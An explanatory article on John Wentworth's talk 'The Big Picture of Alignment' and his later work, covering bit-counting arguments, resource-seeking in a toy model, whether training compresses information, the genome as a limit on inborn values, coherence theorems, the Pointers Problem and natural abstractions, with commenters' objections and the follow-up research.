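# John Wentworth's talk "The Big Picture of Alignment" and the later record of his research agenda

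## The talk and its view of alignment as a search problem

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on alignment theory, presented his view of the problem in a two-part recorded talk, "The Big Picture of Alignment", which he posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2022. Thomas and Eli, in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, name him as a mentor in that year's SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Rob Miles edited the video of the talk. Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021) introduced him as a science communicator focused on AI safety. Miles, Adam Shimi and Alex Flint also asked Wentworth questions on the recording.

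Part one builds intuitions about problems with very many dimensions, treats alignment as one of them, and roughly estimates how complex human values are. It also covers agents made up of subagents and coherence arguments, which derive goal-like behavior from the requirement that an agent not waste resources. Part two, as Wentworth outlined it in *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)*, covers how a model can describe a world larger than itself, the Pointers Problem (human values are about things inside people's own models of the world), and abstraction. He called the talk "not-at-all polished" and said he had rushed the early stretches of part two to leave time for abstraction. He left out timelines (when powerful AI will arrive) and takeoff (how fast it will improve once it does). The talk is mainly an argument about what makes the technical problem hard, and it contains little status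 reporting.

### Search spaces and bits

A search space is the set of all candidate solutions to a problem, such as all possible plans or all possible settings of a neural network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The talk uses "a bit of information" to mean whatever lets you cut that space in half. With 20 bits you can pick out one candidate from about a million, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. A plan of 100 steps with four options at each step is one of $4^{100} = 2^{200}$ plans, so singling it out takes 200 bits. Usually more than one candidate is acceptable, so you need fewer bits. If one plan in $2^k$ is acceptable, $k$ bits are enough to find an acceptable one.

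Wentworth's central claim is that alignment is a problem of this kind. The space of things a powerful optimizer could bring about is enormous, only a tiny part of it is compatible with human values, and the difficulty is getting enough bits about human values to find that part. On this view it hardly matters whether the AI is a singleton (a single system that dominates the world), one of many competitors, a tool, or an oracle that only answers questions, because each has to select something from a vast space and needs a source of bits to do it.

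Wentworth argues in the talk that people cannot supply the bits just by looking at candidates and rejecting the bad ones, because candidates that only look good far outnumber those that are good. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan is good only if it meets 50 independent conditions, that half of all plans meet any given condition, and that a reviewer can check 30 of them. Of the plans that pass review, one in $2^{20}$ is good. A commenter on part one made the same point about randomly generated sorting programs. Most do not run, and most of those that run, pass some tests and look fine to a reader will still fail on some odd input that nobody tried. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make a related argument that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave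 differently on new inputs. They conclude that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

The counting depends on how the candidates arise, though. The same commenter granted that a short, simple program that passes a relevant range of tests very probably does sort, because simplicity rules out most of the programs that pass by luck. But the commenter could not find an equivalent check for a plan that is supposed to preserve human values.

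About 40 minutes into part one, Miles asked how people ever accomplish anything if the spaces are this vast and things that both work and look as if they work are exponentially rare. Wentworth did not answer on the recording. When a commenter repeated the question, Wentworth said it needed its own essay and offered a restatement to think about: "where the hell do humans get all their bits-of-search from?"

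Readers suggested that people succeed by copying what others have worked out, reusing old patterns on new problems, and running experiments in imagination. A later commenter attributed most everyday success to searching a much smaller space. For example, a manager gives a team verbal instructions and never has to specify muscle movements. For unsolved scientific problems, the same commenter pointed to repeated attempts, since a drug discovery team can test thousands of compounds and learn something from each. Another commenter doubted the talk's model, which treats each candidate solution as either working or failing. This commenter argued that real systems have redundancy, so many changes do no harm, and that success comes in degrees.

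These answers explain much of human success without refuting the talk. But the appeal to repeated attempts gives some reason to doubt the claim that the form of the AI is mostly irrelevant. People can try out an oracle's suggestions one at a time and learn from each result, which they can't do with a system that acts once and irreversibly, even though both cases may require the same amount of information.

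### Why resources turn up without agents

Many arguments about dangerous AI rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek money, energy and other resources. Wentworth wanted to reach the same conclusion without assuming an agent. His example has 100 time steps, each with four possible actions: take \$1, do nothing, buy an apple, or buy a banana. The final balance must not be negative.

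A two-step version is small enough to count by hand. Let each fruit cost \$1, and let the balance dip below zero along the way so long as it recovers. There are 16 sequences, and 8 satisfy the rule:

- take \$1 twice, or do nothing twice;
- take \$1 and do nothing, in either order;
- take \$1 and buy an apple, in either order;
- take \$1 and buy a banana, in either order.

Those 8 sequences contain 16 actions, of which 8 are "take \$1", 4 are "do nothing" and 4 are purchases. Nobody in this example wants money, but sequences with more income leave room for more of the other actions.

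For long sequences the shares settle down. There are two ways to spend a dollar and only one way to get it, so sequences with low balances are the more numerous, and nearly all the allowed ones end just above zero. Income and spending then take up the same share $p$ of the steps, which leaves $1-2p$ for doing nothing. Counting the arrangements and maximizing over $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1}{2 + 1/\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.37 .$$

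So "take \$1" fills about 37% of the steps, "do nothing" about 26%, and each fruit about 18%. With 100 steps, the rule allows only about one sequence in 500, which is about nine bits by the talk's measure.

The version in the talk also had the goal of ending up with three apples. A commenter pointed out that this goal is unnecessary, because the rule against a negative balance prunes the idle sequences. Wentworth agreed, and said that in general something is a resource if amounts of it add up and having more of it makes more actions possible.

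Another commenter raised a more damaging objection. The count treats every action sequence as equally likely, but for a trained network they are not. Training selects parameters, and by the talk's own argument about compression, choosing parameters at random favors simple behavior. A network trained on this game might just alternate between taking a dollar and buying an apple, which the commenter thought looked less like seeking power and more like filling a picture with copies of one object.

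The objection undermines the percentages but not the constraint, since the alternating network also has to earn what it spends. The example is also weaker evidence of hoarding than it first appears, because the typical long sequence ends with only two or three dollars. It shows that almost any plan uses resources. Concluding that a system would accumulate them without limit requires further premises, about open-ended goals or uncertainty over future needs.

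### Does optimization compress by default?

That commenter's objection used the talk's own claim that optimization compresses information "by default". Another reader of part one restated the claim using a neural network of width 100 (100 units in a layer) that learns a task a network of width 30 could do perfectly. If we simplify by counting one adjustable number per unit, a solution that uses only 30 of them leaves the other 70 free to take any value, so it corresponds to far more settings than a solution that needs specific values for all 100. A random choice among all the settings that do the task perfectly will therefore almost certainly be one that packs the necessary information into a small part of the network.

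The reader accepted this for random picking but doubted that it describes training. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes small parameter changes that reduce the error on a few examples at a time, so the result may depend on which solutions those steps can reach. Extremely compressed solutions, with 16 bits of information stored in a single 16-bit number, would break at the slightest disturbance and be very hard to reach. Training should tend to find solutions that spread the information out with some redundancy.

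Wentworth replied that robustness to disturbance is itself compression, because if many directions of change do no harm, the information must be in the few directions that do. He added that those directions need not line up with individual parameters. The reader conceded this for truly flat regions but still thought that decent performance all around a solution was a sign of redundancy.

The other reply was empirical. For *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between ten thousand and a million networks per experiment, stopped each when it classified its training data perfectly, and recorded how often each pattern of answers on the test data came up. They compared these frequencies with an estimate of how often the same patterns would appear among networks with randomly drawn parameters that fitted the training data. The two agreed well across several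 architectures and datasets. Wentworth concluded from this that training methods are "not actually very path-dependent in practice".

The experiments did not support a claim that strong. The tasks had only two classes. The random-sampling results came from a mathematical approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, not from sampling actual networks. Mingard and colleagues claimed agreement only to first order, with smaller differences that depend on the training settings.

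Later work on this question, usually called the volume hypothesis, has had mixed results. The hypothesis is that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up most of the volume, so random guessing would find them too. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) supports it in a case close to the width example, where a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels and a typical network that fits them generalizes. But in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that for matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for neural networks, random guessing gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than ignoring the training data. Gradient descent does well in known cases of the same kind. They also proved that for linear networks, with suitable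 scaling, random guessing improves with depth and becomes perfect in the limit.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, measured the gap between random sampling and gradient descent in small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, their basic network reached 28.5% accuracy on new images under random sampling and 58.7% under gradient descent. With 600 images, it reached 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap shrank with more data in most of their comparisons, though in the widest network it was still above ten percentage points at 600 images. If the trend continues at realistic scales, Wentworth's picture becomes more accurate as datasets grow, but these networks are far too small to show whether it does.

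Even if the typical solution and the trained solution were equally accurate, they could differ in ways that no test on the original task would reveal. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that all solved a modular arithmetic task and then had to memorize noisy data. Afterward, randomly sampled networks, which represent the typical solution, kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a standard relative of SGD, dropped to about 75%.

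The most developed mathematics for the compression claim is singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models, neural networks among them, where many parameter settings can produce the same behavior. Its key quantity is the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, a measure of how complex a solution is. After $n$ examples, the probability that Bayesian learning gives to the neighborhood of a solution with error $L$ goes roughly as

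$$e^{-nL}\, n^{-\lambda},$$

so that among solutions with equal error the simpler one wins, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. In the width example, if the error rises quadratically in 30 directions and stays flat in the other 70, $\lambda$ is 15. A solution that pins down all 100 directions has $\lambda = 50$. With ten thousand examples the first is favored by a factor of about $10^{140}$.

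In *The Plan*, the latest of his yearly strategy updates, Wentworth (2025) wrote that singular learning theory, "or something like it", is probably a necessary foundation for understanding what networks learn. A commenter restated the old objection more precisely, arguing that Bayesian learning in effect tries every point in the space, while SGD uses only information about nearby points. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, local search needs a number of steps exponential in 1,000. If it can find the parts in useful chunks of at most 50, the exponent falls to about 50. The commenter, who had not fully worked out the mathematics, gave subset parity as an example with no useful chunks. The task is to learn whether a hidden subset of input bits contains an odd number of ones, and knowing part of the subset does not help.

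Researchers in the area are careful about this step. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to SGD. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, extended its error bounds to data unlike the training data, again for Bayesian learning. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the Bayesian analysis near a point that SGD has reached, which avoids assuming that SGD samples the whole space. The claim that training tends toward compression has held up reasonably well since the talk, but the claim that the route taken by training hardly matters has not.

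### Getting bits about values, or aiming at anything at all

One commenter on part one thought the central claim misplaced the difficulty. As the commenter read Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, the hard part is getting a very capable AI to bring about any particular final result that its makers specify, good or bad. On this view, information about human values is easy to get by comparison, because pointing a camera at almost anything or reading the internet provides plenty, but nobody knows how to turn that information into a system with a chosen effect on the world.

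Wentworth answered that these are the same problem. He argued that a bit is the ability to halve a search space, so anyone who cannot use the data to narrow the space does not have the information. The commenter objected that this is not the technical meaning of information. A channel's capacity limits how much a message can convey but does not guarantee that the receiver can use it. Two people who share no language may have an excellent telephone line and still need a translator.

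Wentworth then conceded that Claude Shannon's formula measures the amount of information but not what the information is about. He thought the difficulty lay more in "getting bits which are actually 'about' 'human values'" than in getting enough bits, and he connected this with the general question of how symbols in a machine come to refer to particular things in the world. The commenter then asked whether aiming an AI at a goal expressed in natural abstractions, concepts that many different minds would share because of how the world is structured, would have anything to do with human values. Wentworth said it would not, and considered that one of the idea's attractions.

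The commenter made the stronger argument. If "information about human values" means whatever lets you steer a system toward them, then the claim that alignment needs enough of it is true by definition and doesn't help locate the difficulty. If it means data in Shannon's sense, the claim is substantive but wrong about the bottleneck, since the data is abundant. Wentworth's amended version, that the bits must be about the right thing, avoids both problems. But it loses much of the simplicity of counting bits, because it requires an account of what human values are and what would make something inside a machine refer to them.

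## Human values as the target

If the bits have to be about human values, it matters how many there are. In *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 1)*, Wentworth made a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from round numbers, starting from the small size of the genome. Whatever people do not learn from their environment has to come from their genes, so the size of the genome limits how complicated the inborn part of human values can be. Wentworth calls this part, which takes in experience and produces a person's values, the generators of human values. One commenter summarized his conclusion as being that the generators are no more complex than "tens or hundreds" of things like a fuzzy face detector, a crude circuit that responds to anything shaped roughly like a face.

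### How much is inborn

"Tens or hundreds" is the talk's number. The arithmetic below is a reconstruction that uses figures from elsewhere.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters and so takes two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Most of this probably does nothing. According to *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022), less than 2% of human DNA codes for proteins, and another 3–13% has changed slowly enough over evolutionary time to suggest that it has a function. Together these come to at most about 110 megabytes, of which the protein-coding part is 15 or less. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, puts the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees at 250 million bits, about 31 megabytes. This doesn't set a tighter limit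 on values, because any values that people share with chimpanzees also need a source.

These totals measure storage space, so they are only an upper limit on the information in a genome. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* points out that a bit has several mathematical definitions, and argues that nobody can yet calculate the total using the one closest to the intuitive idea of information.

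To get from megabytes to a few hundred face detectors, Wentworth set aside the genes for "mere biology", such as those that people share with plants. Humans have about 25,000 genes. If 5% of them shape inborn drives and a crude detector takes ten genes to build, there is room for 125 detectors. The 5% and the ten genes are both invented for illustration, and if either is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the answer. The ceiling in megabytes is much firmer than the talk's figure of a few hundred detectors.

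In a discussion of *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one participant questioned whether the genome limits the brain's complexity at all. They compared DNA to the seed from which a computer game generates a whole landscape, and argued that the process that interprets the seed contains more complexity than the seed does. Someone replied that such a process can't create useful design from nothing. If a particular arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, finding a seed that produces it requires searching through about $2^{100}$ seeds. The reply is the stronger argument, at least for features that evolution selected. The chemistry that interprets DNA is also the same for every organism, so an AI can learn it from other sources.

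The commenter who summarized the estimate also asked how such small generators could be compatible with the common view that human values are complex. Wentworth agreed that the values themselves have no short description, but argued that a simple generator can take in a lot of data and produce something complicated, much as a short training program can produce a neural network that fills gigabytes. He hoped that if researchers could identify the generators and give an AI data like the data people grow up with, the AI could reconstruct human values to within the ordinary variation among people from similar environments.

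*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses "generative" in a different sense, to describe how some values give rise to others. For example, someone who values health will come to value exercise after learning that it helps. The paper argues that an AI can use this structure to infer values that people never show in their behavior. If so, the AI would need fewer observations of each person, however much of human values is inborn.

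One commenter made the most specific objection to the genetic cut. Thyroid disorders affect mood, and mood affects the values people express, so the genes that build the thyroid matter even though it lies outside the brain. The commenter also expected to have different values if human eyes saw ultraviolet light, if skin felt no pain, or if adolescence took two days. Wentworth did not reply. The objection is right about the cut, and it makes "tens or hundreds" hard to defend. It barely affects the ceiling, because restoring every discarded gene still gives at most 750 megabytes.

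A commenter doubted that a human raised without culture would be generally intelligent, let alone share our values. Wentworth found this plausible but thought his argument mostly still held, because culture is part of the environment. In his view, an AI given the generators, plus typical data from some culture, should arrive at values typical of that culture.

This reply also partly answers the objection that people in the Stone Age had much the same genes as people today but different values. The generators were the same but received different data. But the commenter who raised the objection also asked how an AI should choose among the values that different upbringings produce, and Wentworth did not answer. Even with perfect knowledge of the generators, someone would still have to choose which environment to feed in. Another reader applied the talk's own argument to the proposal, saying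 that most systems built from what researchers believe are the generators could look right and still be wrong, but acknowledged that the generators might be simple enough to check.

### Coherence, markets and subagents

Formal work usually represents an agent's values as a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number that the agent tries to make as high as possible. The standard justification comes from coherence theorems, which have the form "either the system maximizes some utility function, or it wastes resources". For example, suppose someone will pay \$1 to swap an apple for a banana, \$1 to swap the banana for a cherry, and \$1 to swap the cherry for the apple. After three trades, this person has the same apple and \$3 less. No utility function fits these preferences, because each fruit would need a higher number than the one before it, so the apple would need a higher number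 than itself.

Wentworth came to doubt the general claim by looking at financial markets. Nobody can reliably pump money out of an efficient market, so by the theorems it should have a utility function. Economists have shown that in general it doesn't, a result they call the nonexistence of a representative agent. Wentworth gave an example in May 2022, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and after some trading with outsiders they hold 150 of each. After one series of trades, they are willing to give two Apple shares for one Google share, while after another they will trade only one for one. Their total holdings are the same in both cases, but the wealth is distributed differently among them.

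Wentworth offered no numbers for the traders, but a simple case is easy to build. One trader always keeps five sixths of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and the other does the reverse. If they are equally rich, equal amounts of money go into each stock and the exchange rate is one to one. If the Google enthusiast has three quarters of the wealth, the share of all money in Google is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

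and one Google share is worth two Apple shares. A utility function over the market's total holdings would have to give a single exchange rate at 150 shares of each, so there isn't one.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth had proposed modeling such systems as committees. Each member, or subagent, has a utility function, and the committee changes course only if no member objects. He showed that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. To handle preferences that depend on history, he split states according to how the system reached them. For example, if a traveler prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia, New York counts as two states, one for each starting point. Wentworth guessed that human behavior is closer to a negotiation among subagents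 than to the work of a single optimizer.

In a later example, David and John share a pizza and accept a change of topping only if both prefer it.

| Rank | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Sausage | Sausage |
| Second | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
| Third | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| Fourth | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Worst | Cheese | Cheese |

John and David will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni would all have the same utility, yet both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The pair therefore has no utility function, even though nobody can lead them through a series of trades that ends where it began.

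The example comes from *Why Not Subagents?*, a June 2023 post in which Wentworth retracted the conclusion. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had persuaded him that John and David are wasting an opportunity. Before any offers arrive, John can agree to stop vetoing some of the swaps from mushroom to anchovy if David stops vetoing some of those from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose at random which vetoes to give up, with the odds set so that anchovy comes up as often as before on average. If ten evenings in a hundred switch from mushroom to anchovy and ten others from anchovy to pepperoni, they have pepperoni on ten more evenings and mushroom on ten fewer, and both are better off. Committees therefore have a reason to sign such contracts until the group behaves like a single utility maximizer.

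The two positions differ over what counts as waste. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker opposing Wentworth grants that a system needs more than being impossible to pump for money to have a utility function. It must also never pass up free money. Markets meet the first condition, and the contract argument concerns the second. That argument depends on members who can make binding agreements and who expect similar offers, and Wentworth and his co-author presented it as a sketch that still needed a rigorous version. Real markets and real people often fail to make such deals, so the committee may still describe them better. But Wentworth abandoned the subagent part of the talk as an account of where a capable agent would end up within about a year and a half of giving it.

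His later treatment of coherence leaves out trading altogether. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers an agent that moves between states, where each action leads to a known next state and only the final state has any value. The value of being in state $s$ at time $t$ is the best value the agent can still reach:

$$V_t(s) = \max_{s'} V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states it can move to next. Now take an agent that could go anywhere at every step but always stays where it is. If it stays in state A when B was available, A must be at least as good as B. If it also stays in B when A was available, B must be at least as good as A. The same holds for every pair, so its behavior can be optimal only if all final states are equally good. The theorem generalizes this: the policies that are optimal only when nothing matters are exactly those whose inconsistent choices link all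 the final states together.

Critics of coherence arguments often object that any behavior fits some utility function. Wentworth accepts this if the utility function can reward each action as it happens. The theorem is not trivial because the values in it concern only the final state, so it applies to agents that act now to bring about something later. It leaves out uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent does not know which state it is in. It also does not show that training will produce an AI with long-range goals.

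### World models larger than the mind

An agent in the real world is uncertain about nearly everything and is smaller than the world it has to model. Wentworth rejects a common picture of ideal reasoning, described in *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, in which the agent lists every possible history of the world, updates the probability of each after every observation, and averages over all of them to choose an action. No brain or computer could hold such a list, especially if it is itself part of the world it is modeling.

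In *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)*, Wentworth proposed programs as a more compact way to represent causal models. A causal model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for how each effect depends on its causes. When the same rule repeats, a short program can represent the whole model. For example, a few lines can state how each day's weather depends on the previous day's, and this describes infinitely many days. The agent can't run such a program to the end, so it uses lazy evaluation, computing only the variables that a particular question requires.

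Values can be lazy too. Suppose that total utility is a sum over many things in the world,

$$U = f_1(X_1) + f_2(X_2) + f_3(X_3) + \dots,$$

and a decision affects only $X_3$. The agent can compare its options by their effect on $f_3(X_3)$ and ignore the rest. Wentworth's example is a stranger in Mumbai, whose happiness he values but never needs to think about, because nothing he does has a predictable effect on it.

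A commenter on part two warned about impossibility results from the theory of computation, especially where several agents model one another. The warning applies to a model that contains itself. A program can include a complete description of its own code, but if it must predict its own answer and then give the opposite, no prediction is correct. Lazy evaluation does not help here, because it only saves work on questions that have an answer. Wentworth claimed only that programs "potentially" allow a model to include itself.

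### The Pointers Problem

If people's values concern variables in a model they never fully evaluate, an AI has to work out what those variables refer to in order to serve those values. Wentworth made this argument in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). For example, if a woman wants the old oak in her garden to be healthy, the AI has to work out what "the oak" and "healthy" refer to in her model.

1. She wants something to be true of the tree itself. If an AI painted the brown leaves green, she would believe she had what she wanted, and she would be mistaken.
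2. She may never find out. She sees leaves and bark, and the rot may be deep in the trunk.
3. "Tree" and "healthy" are latent variables, which she infers in order to explain what she sees. She has no preferences about particular molecules, and people wanted healthy trees long before anyone knew that molecules existed.
4. Latent variables belong to a model, and there may be nothing outside the model that matches them. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy also wants it to be really true, but there are no ghosts.

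The AI has its own model, perhaps of cells, fungi and the flow of water, in which no variable is labeled "healthy". If it plans with the woman's model, it will repeat her mistakes about trees, but her wish may not be defined in its own model. The Pointers Problem is to find which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and to define "correspond".

The obvious ways around the problem fail. An AI might show people pictures of possible worlds and ask them to rank the pictures. Wentworth imagined a world in which a genocide takes place out of sight. People would rank that world lower if its news showed mass graves, so the AI would conclude that they prefer genocides to go unreported. If people ranked the AI's actions instead, they would have to predict the consequences, and some actions might not fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering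 would not have fitted into a premodern one. The AI could also watch what people do, but it could not learn from their behavior how much they value the happiness of people their choices never affect.

In 2020 Wentworth called this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, and in the talk he called it the "single most important barrier". He argued that it comes before the problem of learning values, because "learning" a person's values has no definite meaning until someone can say what the inputs to those values are, and more data would not fix that. He made an exception for an AI that purely imitates humans, which he thought would have other problems. The argument develops his earlier concession that bits must be about the right thing, and it is better than the bit-counting argument that led up to it.

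A reviewer of the post thought the question important but not very new, since Peter de Blanc had described a similar "ontological crisis" for a single agent that changes its own concepts. The reviewer mainly criticized Wentworth for treating the person's model as fixed, whereas people learn. The woman with the oak can discover fungi and still want a healthy tree. The reviewer sketched a formal version in which an agent defines its values in one basic model, and every more detailed hypothesis comes with a translation into that model. The agent can then keep its values when it changes theories, without knowing in advance which detailed hypothesis is true. Passing values to an AI is harder, and the reviewer proposed giving the AI the person's prior beliefs as well as their values. The AI's advantage would then come from extra observations and computing power.

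Another commenter, on part two, asked why we should assume that values exist as hidden quantities that someone could discover. Philosophers have offered several definitions of "values" that an AI could follow, and choosing among them may be partly a dispute about words.

### What kind of thing values are

Wentworth answered most directly in two 2024 posts that model how people learn what they value. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* starts from remarks such as "I thought I wanted X, but then I tried it". People who talk this way have beliefs about their own values and revise them. Wentworth proposed that the evidence for these beliefs is reward, the brain's signals of pleasure and disgust.

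His example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. He tastes it, enjoys it and concludes that he values it. Then he learns that it is made of ant larvae, feels disgust and lowers his estimate of how much he values it. Someone tells him it is healthy, and he raises the estimate again with no new reward signal, because he already believes that he values health. Finally he reflects that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. That explains the disgust without reference to his values, so he partly reverses the earlier reduction. In this example, reward is evidence about his values that other evidence can explain away, whereas in standard reinforcement learning it strengthens whatever behavior came before it.

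In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth explained what beliefs about values refer to by comparing values to a fictional character. Harry Potter does not physically exist, but people can still learn facts about him and make correct predictions about the next book, because the books consistently describe one boy. On this account, a person's values are whatever consistent set of valuations best compresses that person's reward signals. They are a latent variable with no counterpart outside the signals. Wentworth noted that this is an empirical claim. If no consistent set of valuations compresses the signals well, the beliefs don't refer to anything.

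The model is a reasonable answer to the commenter on part two, since it specifies what would have to be true for values to exist. It can also be used to test whether someone's values have changed or only their beliefs about them. If two successive sets of valuations fit a lifetime of rewards better than one, the values changed. Wentworth's examples of such a change are aging and pregnancy, in which the body sends different signals. These examples strengthen the thyroid objection to his estimate of complexity, because in them the body's chemistry helps determine a person's values.

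The weakest part is the treatment of misleading rewards. Wentworth held that someone who feels a drug rush will conclude that the drug is interfering with the reward signal. A commenter replied that some users say they love the drug and mean it, and that whether people regard an urge as their own or as an intrusion depends on how they feel about being someone who pursues it. Another worried about influence from other people. A child whose friends prize dutiful work may come to find it rewarding, and the same child with different parents might have learned to enjoy puzzles instead. An AI could use compression to describe the values that result in each case, but not to determine which influences the person would endorse.

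The model also does not solve the Pointers Problem for the things that people value. The woman's concern for the oak may be a pattern in her reward signals, but the oak itself is in the garden, so an AI still needs a concept of a healthy tree that matches hers.

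## Natural abstraction, from the talk to natural latents

The Pointers Problem would be easier if an AI were likely to develop the woman's concept of a healthy tree by itself. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that it would. On AXRP he divided the hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of minds in our world converge on roughly the same concepts, these are mostly the concepts people use, and they mostly summarize information that matters far away. If the first two claims are right, the AI's model contains something that corresponds to "healthy", and the remaining task is to find it and build the AI's goal from it.

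*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of this research, explains the third claim with the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse could never predict how the movements of individual hairs on the cat would affect it, because noise soon swamps them. The cat's position and direction do affect the mouse predictably, and they would matter just as much to an animal with quite different goals.

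Wentworth's favorite evidence is how children learn words. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible pictures made of a million black or white dots, and so $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort them into apples and everything else. If each labeled example supplies one bit, learning "apple" by elimination would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ examples. Children need one or two, so they must have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word. But this doesn't show where the list comes from. It might reflect inborn machinery that all human brains share and an AI would lack.

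### What survives at a distance

Wentworth's post on part two of the talk links to *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), in which he states the idea mathematically. One of its examples is a box of gas, whose molecules collide constantly. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about where they are going. For billiard balls, Wentworth estimated that the uncertainty roughly doubles with each collision, so 30 collisions turn a billionth of a degree into about one degree. Before long, no realistic measurement of the gas's starting state helps to predict where a given molecule will be.

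Energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are exceptions, because they stay constant. Anyone predicting the gas far into the future has to rely on these three quantities or on equivalents such as temperature, density and pressure. Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea, pointed out that this applies to a superintelligence too. Unless it can simulate every molecule almost perfectly, extra intelligence does not improve its long-range predictions.

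The theorem describes a chain of messages $M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots$, each depending only on the one before, as in the children's game of telephone. For the gas, the messages are the states of all the molecules at successive times. The information that $M_n$ contains about $M_0$ can never increase along the chain and can never fall below zero, so it approaches some limit. Close to the limit, each step loses almost nothing. Wentworth proved that a step loses exactly nothing only if some feature of the message passes through unchanged,

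$$f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) \quad \text{with probability 1},$$

and this feature carries everything the message still reveals about $M_0$. Features that are only nearly conserved do not last. If each player passes on a yes or no and gets it wrong 1% of the time, the hundredth player has the original answer 57% of the time and the two-hundredth 51%.

Copying can preserve information even when every step is noisy. Suppose you cut two strings to match an original, with a typical error of 1 mm each, then cut two more to match each of those, and so on, discarding the older strings each time. No single string is reliable, but the average length of a whole generation stays within about 1 mm of the original, however many generations pass. With only one copy per generation, the typical error would reach 10 mm after a hundred generations.

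Wentworth developed this into a second definition in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, which he posted in the same month as part two of the talk. In his example, a genome is discarded at random from a collection and replaced with one generated from the pattern in the others, and this is repeated many times. A sequence that all the genomes share will survive. He proposed that abstractions consist of whatever this process conserves.

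These results did not deal with approximation. People use abstractions at finite distances, and Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a rotating gear. Its speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases it long before it could affect another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance leaves it out. Soares found that the result about discarding and replacing variables required infinitely many variables. He also constructed a case in which the answer for infinitely many variables was not the limit of the answers for finitely many. He objected that the world has only finitely many windows, so the theorem could not explain the concept of a window.

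A commenter on the Telephone Theorem thought it nearly tautological, because you can always predict $M_0$ as well as possible from $M_n$ by keeping the entire probability distribution of $M_0$ given $M_n$, and that distribution stops changing once no more information is being lost. The commenter wanted a way to find simple quantities like pressure in an unfamiliar system. Wentworth hoped that the summaries would turn out to be small, and argued in the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that something like this must often be true for science to work. He had also called it "basically proven", but agreed after the review that this was too strong. He also agreed about finite systems, and said they had proved harder than he expected.

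### Two conditions on a latent variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replaced infinite distance with two conditions that a finite system can satisfy approximately. Take two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent variable $\Lambda$. It is a natural latent if it satisfies both of these:

- **Mediation:** once you know $\Lambda$, neither part tells you anything more about the other, so $P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$.
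- **Redundancy:** you can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ with probability 1.

For two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium, temperature satisfies both conditions to a good approximation. You can measure it in either region, and once you know it, learning about the molecules in one region doesn't help you predict those in the other.

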